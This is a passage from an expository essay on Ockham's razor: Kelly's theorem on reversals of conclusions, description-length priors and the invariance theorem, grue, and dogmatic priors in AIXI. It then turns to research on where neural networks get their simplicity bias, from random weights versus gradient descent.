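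The timing of reversals matters when a learner has already gone wrong. Suppose it said "one" before seeing any effects. Switching to "none" takes one reversal whether it happens now or next year. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, point out that counting reversals alone therefore gives this learner no reason to hurry, whereas considering when they occur does. They argue that a later reversal is worse in inquiry, although economists usually treat a later loss as a smaller one. A belief that true information could still overturn isn't knowledge, they say, so reversing sooner brings the inquirer closer to knowledge.

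### Learners with priors

Many learners state whichever hypothesis currently has the most weight, so how often they reverse their conclusions depends on their priors. Suppose a device contains either one effect or none. If there is an effect, it has a 0.1 chance of appearing in each period until it does.

Suppose a learner starts with a prior of 0.6 on "one effect" and 0.4 on "none", and each period without an effect multiplies the weight on "one effect" by 0.9. After three such periods the weights are 0.437 and 0.4, and after four they are 0.394 and 0.4, so the learner switches to "none". If the effect then appears, the learner switches back, which makes two reversals. A learner with a prior of 0.6 on "none" starts with that conclusion, becomes more confident with each period without an effect, and reverses once if the effect appears.

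On these figures, the prior favouring "none" leads to fewer reversals on average, not just in unlucky cases, whether or not there is an effect. If there is an effect, it has a 34 per cent chance of appearing within four periods, in which case the learner that expected it never reverses. That learner still averages 1.31 reversals, while the learner that favours "none" reverses exactly once. If there is no effect, the learner that expected one reverses once and the other never does.

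This advantage disappears when complexity is common enough and the learner's prior reflects that. Suppose nine out of ten such devices contain an effect, and a learner starts with a prior of 0.9 on "one effect". It switches to "none" only after 21 empty periods, by which time most existing effects will have appeared. It averages about 0.3 reversals, compared with 0.9 for a learner that starts with "none". A learner whose prior matches the true share of devices with an effect begins to average fewer reversals than the learner that starts with "none" when that share is about three-quarters.

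Kelly gives a more general calculation for a learner that starts with the conclusion "one or more" and switches to "none" if no effect has appeared after a fixed number of periods. Let a be the probability that there is no effect, b the probability that an effect appears before the learner would switch, and c the probability that one appears later. The learner's expected number of reversals is a + 2c, while the Ockham learner's is b + c. Since the three probabilities add up to one, the Ockham learner has fewer expected reversals exactly when b is below one half. For this to hold however long the other learner waits to switch, "none" must have a probability of at least one half.

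Kelly concludes that an argument based on expected reversals either requires assuming that simple answers are probable or counts against Ockham's razor, so he bases his own argument on worst cases.

A prior that favours fewer effects doesn't guarantee Ockham behaviour. Suppose a learner gives "no effects" a prior probability of 1/2, "one" 1/4, "two" 1/8 and so on, and each existing effect independently has a 0.1 chance of showing per period. If two effects appear in the first period, that suggests there are many, and "three" becomes 1.35 times as probable as "two". The learner therefore answers "three", then returns to "two" after three periods with no new effects. A learner that reported only the number of effects seen so far would have avoided this reversal. Kelly still expects the Bayesian methods in common use to be efficient when their priors seem intuitive.

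### Random methods and noisy data

The 2007 theorem covers only learners that always respond to the same evidence in the same way. In many games, a player can do better in the worst case by choosing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit any fixed choice but not an even mixture of all three. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore asked whether a learner that randomises could beat the Ockham learner.

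Reversals were counted in two ways. The expected number of reversals is the average count over the learner's random choices. The number of reversals in chance is the sum of every fall in the probability that the learner will give a particular answer. For instance, if the probability of the answer "none" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, that adds 0.7 to the total.

The forcing argument works on both counts. A learner that reaches the truth must become increasingly likely to state S for as long as nothing new appears. An effect can therefore stay hidden until the probability of S is above, say, 0.999. The learner must later abandon S with almost the same probability, so n further effects can force reversals in chance arbitrarily close to n. Randomising can't noticeably improve on the worst case of a stalwart Ockham learner.

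Choosing conclusions at random can easily increase the number of reversals. Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin in each period to decide whether to say "none" or stay silent. In each period after the first, the chance that it said "none" in the previous period and drops it now is one in four. Over 100 periods, that makes about 25 reversals on average, even if nothing happens.

Counting only reversals requires three extra assumptions. Each theory must correspond to exactly one set of effects, and the learner must never state a theory that the data have refuted. Also, no chain of possible sets of effects may stop short while others continue. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson say that common problems, such as finding a polynomial law or a network of causes among a fixed set of variables, meet this last condition.

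In most sciences the randomness comes from the data. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a quantity's average is exactly zero. If the true average is slightly above zero, a researcher using a sound test will probably conclude that it is zero from a small sample and that it is not zero from a large enough one. This reversal is unavoidable, and it resembles the appearance of an effect. But a statistical test always has some chance of producing the more complex conclusion too early, so it can satisfy Ockham's razor only approximately. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson did not prove the general theorem for statistical data.

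Konstantin Genin's *Dissertation Abstract* reports that he extended the framework to statistical inference as scientists and machine-learning researchers practise it. He calls a method progressive if, whichever theory is true, the chance that the method selects the true theory rises with sample size. Many textbook tests fail this standard because a slightly larger sample can make them less likely to detect a real effect. Genin proved that for typical problems there is a method that keeps any such drop in probability below a limit chosen in advance.

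In *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* (2016), Hanti Lin, Kelly and Genin return to the gap between methods that reach the truth in the long run and the conclusions scientists draw in the short run. They count reversals and also cycles, in which a learner states a conclusion, drops it and comes back to it, as the guesser did with "one". *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) applies the same standard to groups. Its agents may see different evidence and tolerate different numbers of changes of mind, and they follow Ockham's razor instead of updating probabilities.

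### Does efficiency justify predictions?

Fitzpatrick (2013) argues in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* that Kelly's theorem supports a strategy of choosing simpler theories but gives no reason to trust their predictions. Airline passengers rely on standard aerodynamics continuing to hold. A rival theory could agree with every past flight yet predict that aircraft judged safe will start crashing tomorrow. Kelly says that simplicity separates such theories. But if the only advantage of choosing the simpler one is avoiding a possible extra reversal of conclusion, the passengers have no reason to expect it to predict better.

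Fitzpatrick considers two replies Kelly could make. The first is that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so efficiency is the most anyone can hope for. Fitzpatrick agrees that the problem is unsolved, but thinks an account of science that gives no confidence in predictions leaves out too much. The second is to attach probabilities to theories, chosen so that the learner reaches the truth efficiently. But the only reason for choosing those probabilities would be how well they worked in the long run, and this wouldn't make tomorrow's prediction any more reliable.

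The objection is convincing against Kelly's broader view, which Fitzpatrick also discusses, that a belief is justified if an efficient method selects it, but it doesn't affect the theorem. After a hundred empty periods, the efficient policy allows the learner to say "none", but it doesn't estimate the chance that the next period will be empty too. That would need a further assumption, such as the 0.1 chance per period used above. The Occam bound, by contrast, covers predictions but not the truth of the hypothesis.

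Fitzpatrick also doubts that scientists often have methods guaranteed to reach the truth. No method has that guarantee when two theories agree on all possible data. Kelly accepts this and claims only that Ockham's razor leads to a theory that fits everything observable.

### The worst case and the meaning of "complex"

A commenter on the forum post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* complained that the rules of the game, combined with a hostile Nature, seem designed to make Ockham's razor win. The proof requires only that the learner can't rule out the worst-case sequences of events, so Nature needn't be hostile. In the example with priors of 0.6, the learner that favoured "none" also did better when effects appeared at random. But the complaint is fair when the learner knows something about how common effects are or when they occur. For example, a learner that knows nine devices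 in ten contain an effect has good reason to ignore the worst case.

It is harder to say what makes one answer more complex than another. Kelly's general definition is based on the forcing argument. Events can force every learner that is sure to reach the truth through certain sequences of answers, and a world's complexity depends on how long these sequences can be before the learner reaches the right answer. Roughly, a complex world can look like a simple one for any length of time, but not the other way round. For example, a world with 256 particles can look like one with 254 while two of them stay hidden.

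Defining complexity by forced reversals risks circularity, because the definition will favour a method that minimises them. Kelly answers that when he applies the definition to polynomials, causal networks and conservation laws, it picks out the features that people already regard as complex. In *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi, who calls Kelly a friend, finds the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling but expects the problems to be solvable.

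The definition also depends on the question, so the same past behaviour can lead to different predictions. The commenter on the forum post describes a device that has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. If the task is to name a finite total number of particles, Kelly's principle doesn't predict that another will come in ten seconds. The post's author suggests asking whether the device always emits a particle on schedule or only sometimes. "Always" is then simpler, because a device that sometimes misses can keep to the schedule for any length of time.

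### Reversals caused by the language

A learner's conclusions can depend on the language used to describe its hypotheses, because the language determines how long each description is. Suppose hypothesis A takes 10 bits to write and hypothesis B takes 14. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so A starts with 16 times the weight of B. In a different language, B may be shorter and start with more weight than A.

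| | One language | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Length of A | 10 bits | 18 bits |
| Length of B | 14 bits | 12 bits |
| Prior odds of A to B | 16 to 1 | 1 to 64 |

If the data favour B by 4 to 1, a learner using one language still prefers A by 4 to 1, while a learner using the other prefers B by 256 to 1. They agree only if the data favour B by more than 16 to 1 or A by more than 64 to 1. Between those limits, a researcher who translated the hypotheses from one language into the other would reverse the conclusion without any new data.

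The language can also change how many times a learner reverses its conclusion. Let A be "no effect" and B be "one effect", and suppose that an existing effect has a 0.1 chance of showing in each period. The learner with A-to-B odds of 16 to 1 starts with "no effect" and reverses at most once. The learner with odds of 1 to 64 starts with "one effect", switches to "no effect" after 40 periods in which nothing shows, and has to switch back if the effect then appears.

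A preference for short descriptions can even rank a larger total above a smaller one. The forum post writes numbers using only ones, plus signs, multiplication signs and brackets. In this notation, eleven can be written as a sum of eleven ones, but twelve can be written as three times four, which needs only seven. A learner that has counted eleven effects and prefers shorter expressions would have a reason to guess twelve, which Kelly's theorem penalises.

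### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can affect the length of an object's shortest program. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that every object's shortest program in the first is at most c bits longer than its shortest program in the second. The proof uses an interpreter, written in the first language, that runs programs written in the second. Putting the interpreter in front of a program in the second language gives a program in the first that produces the same object. This adds only the interpreter's length, c, which is the same for every object.

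The same argument works in the opposite direction, so a change of language can alter the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of at most 2^(c + d), where c and d are the lengths in bits of the interpreters in each direction. As data accumulate without limit, evidence that separates the hypotheses will eventually outweigh any fixed factor.

With finite data, the constant can determine the outcome. If each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a change of language could shift the comparison by up to 2,000 bits. Each empty period in the example with effects provides about 0.15 bits of evidence against "one effect", so overcoming 2,000 bits would take about 13,000 of them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, make a similar point about Solomonoff's predictor. If the shortest program for a sequence is more than m bits long, the limit on errors does not guarantee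 that the predictor will get any of the first m bits right.

Kelly calls the theorem "scant comfort" for anyone who wants to justify Ockham's razor. The constants can be arbitrarily large, so for any list of simplicity rankings, there is a language that overturns them. He finds it hard to see how arbitrary conventions for reading symbols could help anyone discover the truth about particles or galaxies.

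### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's best-known example shows that the problem extends to the way people record data. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first observed before some future time t, or blue and first observed at t or later. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colours swapped. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first observed at t or later.

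In ordinary English, "all green" looks shorter than "all grue", because describing "grue" requires stating the change at t. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "all green" is longer, because it means grue before t and bleen afterwards. If t could be any of a million days, stating it takes about 20 bits, so switching languages moves the prior odds from about a million to one for "green" to about a million to one for "grue". The constant in the invariance theorem is small here, but no observation before t can offset it, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then.

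Kelly's approach deals with this differently, by counting reversals, which renaming the colours doesn't change. In Fitzpatrick's version, based on work by Oliver Schulte, either all emeralds are green or they are grue for some unknown t. A learner that starts with "green" reverses at most once, when the first blue emerald appears. A learner that starts with "grue from 2050" may have to switch to "green" if emeralds found after that date are still green, and then switch again if a blue one turns up later.

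The result still depends on which worlds the inquirer regards as possible. "All green" counts as the simple answer because the alternatives include a switch to blue at any date. Suppose the possible worlds were instead one that switches to blue in 2050 and others that match it until some unknown date and then depart from it. By the same reasoning, "grue from 2050" would then be the simple answer. Kelly's measure doesn't depend on vocabulary, but the inquirer still needs a reason to start with one set of possible worlds rather than another.

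### Agents that never collect the evidence

A passive learner receives the next observation regardless of what it predicts, so more data can eventually correct a bad prior. An agent that chooses actions may never see the data it needs to correct one. Leike and Hutter study this problem in AIXI, a theoretical agent that extends Solomonoff's predictor. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

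The main example is a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy (a rule for acting), however poor. It includes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The prior gives this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and spreads a much smaller weight, say 0.005, over the usual mixture of environments. While the agent follows the policy, the two predict the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing environment.

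Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the agent thinks leaving the policy has only about a 1 per cent chance of bringing any reward, so it stays as long as it expects more than 0.01 from staying. Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random, yet the agent never abandons it. The agent makes no reversals because it never runs the test that would show it was wrong.

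The language behind this prior needn't be especially strange by the usual measure, since with these numbers it can run any program from the ordinary language using only 7 extra bits. A passive learner could overcome a 7-bit difference with a few informative observations. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the length of the policy's description.

Adding exploration helps, because it makes the agent try actions that its prior advises against. Leike and Hutter warn that a general guarantee requires too much exploration, including actions that the agent considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The problem doesn't arise in every setting. For example, an agent that maximises only its next reward is unaffected by the threat of future punishment and predicts sequences well.

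A natural choice of programming language that excluded such priors would help. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010 by studying how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the stable average he needed does not exist. Requiring short interpreters to and from a reference language doesn't solve the problem, because we still have to choose the reference language.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that a theory of induction needs a formal and universal measure of simplicity. But *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues that there is no such measure, because what counts as simple depends on the learner's perspective and prior beliefs. Kelly notes that people who build learners that minimise description length already choose the code to suit the problem.

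## Where neural networks get their simplicity bias

The designer of a learner that minimises description length sets the learner's preference by choosing the code. Nobody writes such a code for a neural network. Its designers choose an architecture, which includes the number of layers and how units respond to their inputs, and a training procedure that reduces the network's errors. A preference for simple functions still appears, and researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the architecture and how much from training.

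### The random-label puzzle

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones and trained popular networks on the result. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and naturally did badly on new images. With the original labels, the same networks fitted their training data and did well on new images.

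Classical generalisation guarantees apply to model classes of limited capacity, and a class that can fit random labels on a large dataset has far too much. Networks fit those labels through training, so training does not keep their effective capacity low by reaching only a small part of what they can express.

Explicit penalties on complexity do not fully explain why neural networks generalise well either. Zhang and colleagues switched off three common ones: training on altered copies of the images, penalising large weights, and disabling random units during training. Accuracy on new images fell slightly but stayed high.

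Noisy labels make the problem worse. Suppose that, because of the noise, even the best possible classifier gets 10 per cent of new cases wrong. A network with no training errors then has a gap of at least ten percentage points between its training error and its true error, however much data it was trained on. No theorem that guarantees a small gap can apply to such a network, yet it can still predict well.

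In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern called double descent. As they enlarged a class of hypotheses, the error on new cases first fell and then rose, as classical theory predicts. The error peaked where the class was just large enough to fit every training example, then fell again as the class kept growing. They explained the second fall by arguing that a larger class contains more perfect fits, so the smoothest of them is at least as smooth as before. In 2021 Peter Bartlett and colleagues explained how a perfect fit to noisy data can be harmless in some linear models and simplified networks. In these cases the learned function is the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise in the training labels and has little effect elsewhere.

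These explanations all need the learner to pick a simple function from the many that fit, so they need a source for that preference.

### What random weights compute

One source is that some functions are produced by more settings of the weights than others. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a third number, called the bias, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. If each of the three numbers is either −1 or 1, there are eight possible settings. Three of them produce the function "always no", and the other five each produce a different function. Picking the three numbers at random therefore gives "always no" 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for picking at random from the sixteen possible functions of two such inputs.

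The same thing happens on a much larger scale in networks with many layers. The probability P(f) that randomly drawn weights produce a function f acts as the network's prior over functions before training. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported in 2018 that this probability falls roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rises. They argued that this could explain why networks generalise, if real data are also simple. But they had no good way of weakening the bias to see whether accuracy fell with it, so some other property of the networks could have been responsible for the generalisation.

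### An experiment with seven inputs

Louis's group found a way to vary the bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations of values, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The main network had ten layers of 40 units, which is provably enough to express all of them.

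To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a fixed order as a string of bits and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to the methods used in common file compressors. It counts how many new patterns appear along the string, so irregular strings score higher than constant ones. This measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, and other measures gave similar results.

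Mingard and colleagues could vary the bias because the network used tanh as its activation function, which turns each unit's total input into its output. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. A tanh network with small random weights is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs lead to similar outputs, but spreading the weights more widely moves it into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million sets of weights at each of several standard deviations from 1 to 8 and recorded which function each set produced. The bias towards simple functions weakened as the standard deviation increased.

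Even the most chaotic network heavily favoured simple functions, with its simplest about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This preference was still too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The table shows an idealised version of the problem, in which a function's weight halves with every extra bit under the strong bias and with every two extra bits under the weak bias.

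| Complexity | Number of functions | Total weight, strong bias | Total weight, weak bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 2²⁰ | 1 | 2¹⁰, about 1,000 |
| 40 bits | about 2⁴⁰ | 1 | 2²⁰, about 1 million |
| 60 bits | about 2⁶⁰ | 1 | 2³⁰, about 1 billion |

With the strong bias, the number of functions grows with complexity as fast as the probability of each one falls, so a random draw is as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. With the weak bias, a random draw usually gives a complex function because there are so many more of them. Mingard and colleagues found that simple and complex functions were almost equally likely at a standard deviation of 1, and that complex functions were much more likely at 8.

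They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them uniformly at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased network did well when the target function was simple, and the weakly biased one did significantly worse. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

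The two networks also tended to err in opposite directions. Across 1,000 training runs for each of three targets, the function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network usually found functions that were more complex. A strong simplicity bias can therefore lead a learner to too simple a rule, even when training and test cases come from the same source, while a weak one leaves it with needlessly complex rules.

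In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. A limit below the target's complexity usually made a perfect fit impossible, and error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further made a uniform learner steadily worse but hardly affected the strongly biased network, which rarely learned the extra functions. A strong bias towards simple functions can therefore have much the same effect as a limit on complexity, without excluding any functions.

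### Predicting the result of training

So far, the experiment relates the prior to accuracy but doesn't show what training does. If gradient descent found functions in proportion to their prior weight among those that fit, Bayes' rule would predict its results. As in the Occam bound, a function with error ε fits m random examples with probability roughly (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying this probability by the function's prior weight gives its expected share of the training results, after rescaling so the shares add up to one.

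There are far too many functions to do this for each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each level, they multiplied the total prior weight by the average chance of fitting for the five most accurate functions they had found there. They compared the predictions with the results of 1,000 training runs, for three targets and several sizes of training set. The predictions captured the main trends for both the strongly and the weakly biased network, and using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

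They also compared trained networks with an exact calculation for infinitely wide networks, and the results were close. On this task, then, gradient descent behaves much as if it drew random weights until some fit the training data, but it is far faster.

### The complaint about scale

The journal's published *Peer Review File* shows that one referee rejected the article twice. This referee called the setting of seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units "extremely unrealistic" and proposed a title limiting the claim to networks of that size. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learn about magnets from similarly simplified models. They added that their network can express every function of its inputs and can easily overfit, and that the infinitely wide version behaves in nearly the same way. A second referee liked the small model but wanted the larger tests to be more prominent. A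 third asked what the work added to existing theory about infinitely wide networks, and recommended publication after a revision.

The larger tests used small images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The networks had layers of 200 units and trained on 1,000 digits or 5,000 CIFAR images. Widening the spread of the initial weights, or adding layers, made the networks less accurate on new images. Wider spreads also produced more complex functions before training according to a different complexity measure, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed. Corrupting a quarter or half of the training labels made the target more complex, and the strongly biased network then lost much of its advantage in accuracy.

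These results fit the account but are weaker evidence than the Boolean ones. The spread of the initial weights affects the prior, but it also affects where gradient descent starts, and a bad starting point can spoil training for other reasons. In the Boolean task, the predictions from Bayes' rule help rule out that alternative explanation. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate these predictions for images because the systems were too large. They also accept that gradient descent itself may add useful biases, and think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from such biases. The referee was therefore right about the limits of the detailed evidence, but wrong to dismiss a small model that allows measurements nobody can make on a large one.

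### Activation functions

The strength of the bias depends on the activation function. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. In the Boolean task, Mingard and colleagues found that spreading the initial weights more widely barely changed the bias of a ReLU network but greatly weakened the bias of a tanh network.

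Damien Teney and colleagues studied untrained networks in a 2024 article subtitled "Random networks are not random functions". Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko write in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that Teney's group showed that the vast majority of weight settings give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that the group traces the simplicity bias to the standard ReLU activation function. If that is correct, many layers and weights do not by themselves make a network favour simple functions, and a designer could change the bias by changing the activation function. The group's 2025 argument about learning from tables built on this work.

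### What gradient descent adds

Training is the other possible source. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. The stochastic version uses a few examples at a time. Because gradient descent starts from particular weights and moves in small steps, it reaches some perfect fits to the training data and misses others, although the algorithm has no explicit rule for ranking them. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias.

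The clearest result concerns linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. If one boundary separates the two classes perfectly, many others usually do too. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a standard measure of error converges on the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example.

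A case with one input shows why. Suppose the largest "no" example is at 2 and the smallest "yes" example is at 6, so that any threshold between them fits. The logistic loss, the usual measure of error, keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after every label is right. With a threshold at 3, the "no" example is 1 away and the "yes" example is 3 away. The nearer example has about 5.7 times as much influence on the next correction when the weight on the input is 1, and about 22,000 times as much when the weight has grown to 5. The corrections therefore push the threshold away from the nearer example, and it settles at 4, halfway between the two.

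A wide margin is a form of simplicity because the threshold doesn't need to be stated precisely. A threshold of 4 could be off by almost 2 in either direction and still fit, so one digit is enough to state it. But lowering a threshold from 2.001 to 1.999 puts the largest "no" example on the wrong side. Flatness is a similar idea for whole networks. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely increase the error, so the weights need less precise values. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* reports on research suggesting that instabilities during training steer gradient descent towards such solutions. Researchers still dispute whether flatness itself improves generalisation.

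### Simple patterns first

Gradient descent also learns some parts of a function sooner than others. Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks which can memorise noise still learn simple patterns first. Others found that a network learns the low frequencies of a function, meaning its broad, slowly varying part, before its fine detail.

For models that are linear in their weights, the error splits into separate components, and each step of gradient descent removes a fixed fraction of each one. Suppose a step removes 10 per cent of a broad component and 0.1 per cent of a finely detailed one. After 50 steps, 0.5 per cent of the broad component remains, compared with 95 per cent of the detailed one. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, so roughly the same calculation applies to them. Which components shrink fastest depends on the architecture,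 so this bias of gradient descent comes partly from the network's design.

The order in which a network learns matters most when training stops early, because the network has then learned the broad pattern but little of the noise. If training continues until every label fits, the network learns the noise as well, and its accuracy on new cases depends on how much learning the noise distorts the broad pattern.

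### Grokking

In some tasks, the order seems to be reversed. A network first fits all its training examples while failing on new ones, and starts to get the new ones right only much later. Researchers at OpenAI described this in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic and similar tasks, and called it grokking. Suppose a network has to add two numbers from 0 to 99 and give the last two digits, and trains on half of the 10,000 possible sums. The rule for addition gives the answer to every sum, while a memorised list of 5,000 answers covers only the half used in training.

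A common explanation of grokking is that gradient descent quickly finds a solution that memorises the training data, and a slow pressure towards smaller weights then moves the network to the general rule. On this account, grokking is a simplicity bias that acts late in training, where a simpler solution is one with smaller weights.

Xiaotian Zhang and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025). A liquid that cools too quickly can set as a disordered glass because its molecules have no time to form a crystal. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient-based training can similarly "cool" the weights too quickly and trap a network in a solution that does not generalise. They built an experimental training method from a technique for simulating molecules. It removed the delay without constraining the weights, and it found general solutions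 with large weights. So the networks they studied don't need small weights to learn the general rule.

In the networks studied, general solutions occupied much more of the space of possible weights than training results would suggest. The architecture of these networks favours the general rule, but gradient descent delays learning it.

### Random sampling against training

According to the volume hypothesis, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more space than those that don't, which is why gradient descent finds them. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and tested it with a method they called guess and check. They drew weights at random, kept the networks that fit every training example, and measured how well those did on new cases. They concluded that these networks did about as well as trained ones, and that any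 bias in gradient descent was secondary.

Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the test in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found a flaw in it. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and produced 2,000 networks that fit them by each method. With the starting weights that Chiang's group had used, trained networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and randomly sampled ones 82.8 per cent. But those starting weights were too large. They made the outputs so confident that the measured error was already tiny once every label was right, and training almost stopped. With standard starting weights, the trained networks averaged 96.3 per cent. The randomly sampled networks did no better than before, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which label this kind of network gives.

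Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from randomly sampled networks that already fitted the data, and almost all of them improved. They infer that the best solutions occupy only a small part of the space of perfect fits. Trained networks had larger margins.

Changing the networks' width and depth helped to separate the bias of gradient descent from that of the architecture. Making the networks wider improved trained ones but left random ones about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to gradient descent. Adding layers made random networks worse, and trained ones either worse or no better, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

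Their results are evidence for both sources. Chance accuracy on these images is about 50 per cent, so random sampling alone accounts for about 33 of the 46 points by which trained networks beat chance. However, this result comes from one easy pair of digits, and guess and check works only with very little data. A random labelling of 16 images into two classes is right on average once in 65,536 tries, and for 32 images, the most that Peleg and Hein used, once in 4.3 billion.

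Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training error and performance on new data. Physicists call the logarithm of that amount entropy. Across four tasks, the most common kind of network with low training error generally did better on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

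### Between 30 and 600 images

Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues had used large samples. To explore the range in between, Pakman's group used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among ten categories. Half of their experiments used MNIST digits and half used Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

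Pakman and colleagues used three networks, with 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights, in which every weight is either −1 or 1. They estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Random guessing would be hopeless for this, since a random labelling of 600 images into ten categories is entirely correct once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries.

Their sampling method, the Wang-Landau algorithm, comes from statistical physics. It starts from some setting of the weights and repeatedly proposes flipping a few of them, usually between three and nine. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of accuracies is, and is more likely to accept a flip that leads to a combination it estimates to be rare. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes further visits less likely. Once the visits are spread evenly across combinations, the estimates show the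 relative number of settings that produce each one. The algorithm then repeats this with smaller updates to refine the estimates. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives accuracy on new images, first for the most common kind of network that fits the training set perfectly, then for networks trained by gradient descent on the whole training set at once.

| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
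|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base network | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| Digits, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Clothing, base network | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Clothing, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Clothing, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

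Gradient descent leads by 21 to 30 points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes dominant as data accumulate. They also found that perfectly fitting networks became more alike in accuracy as the training set grew, so a random one was increasingly likely to be close to the most common kind.

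The trend holds but is less regular than this summary suggests. Gradient descent's lead over random sampling always shrinks between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, it grows again for the deeper network on digits, from 8.3 to 12.6 points, and with stochastic gradient descent it grows slightly in three of the six cases. The trend also depends on whether the lead is measured in points or as a ratio of errors. On digits, the randomly sampled base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. By that ratio, the lead grows between 30 and 600 images for all three networks on digits but shrinks for all three on clothing.

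Gradient descent is also still ahead in every case, so the experiment never reaches the situation Yang and colleagues describe, in which typical networks beat trained ones. More data may close the gap, but the two groups also used different tasks and kinds of network. It is also unclear why random sampling improved with width in five of the six comparisons here but hardly at all in Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and datasets, and say their networks with two-valued weights are not meant to model large modern systems.

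On present evidence, both random weights and gradient descent contribute to the simplicity bias. Random weights already favour functions that generalise far better than chance, and well-run gradient descent improves on them in most of the direct comparisons on small image sets. How much each contributes in a network with billions of weights is unknown, because nobody can run the same random-sampling comparison on a network that large.

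### The missing theorem

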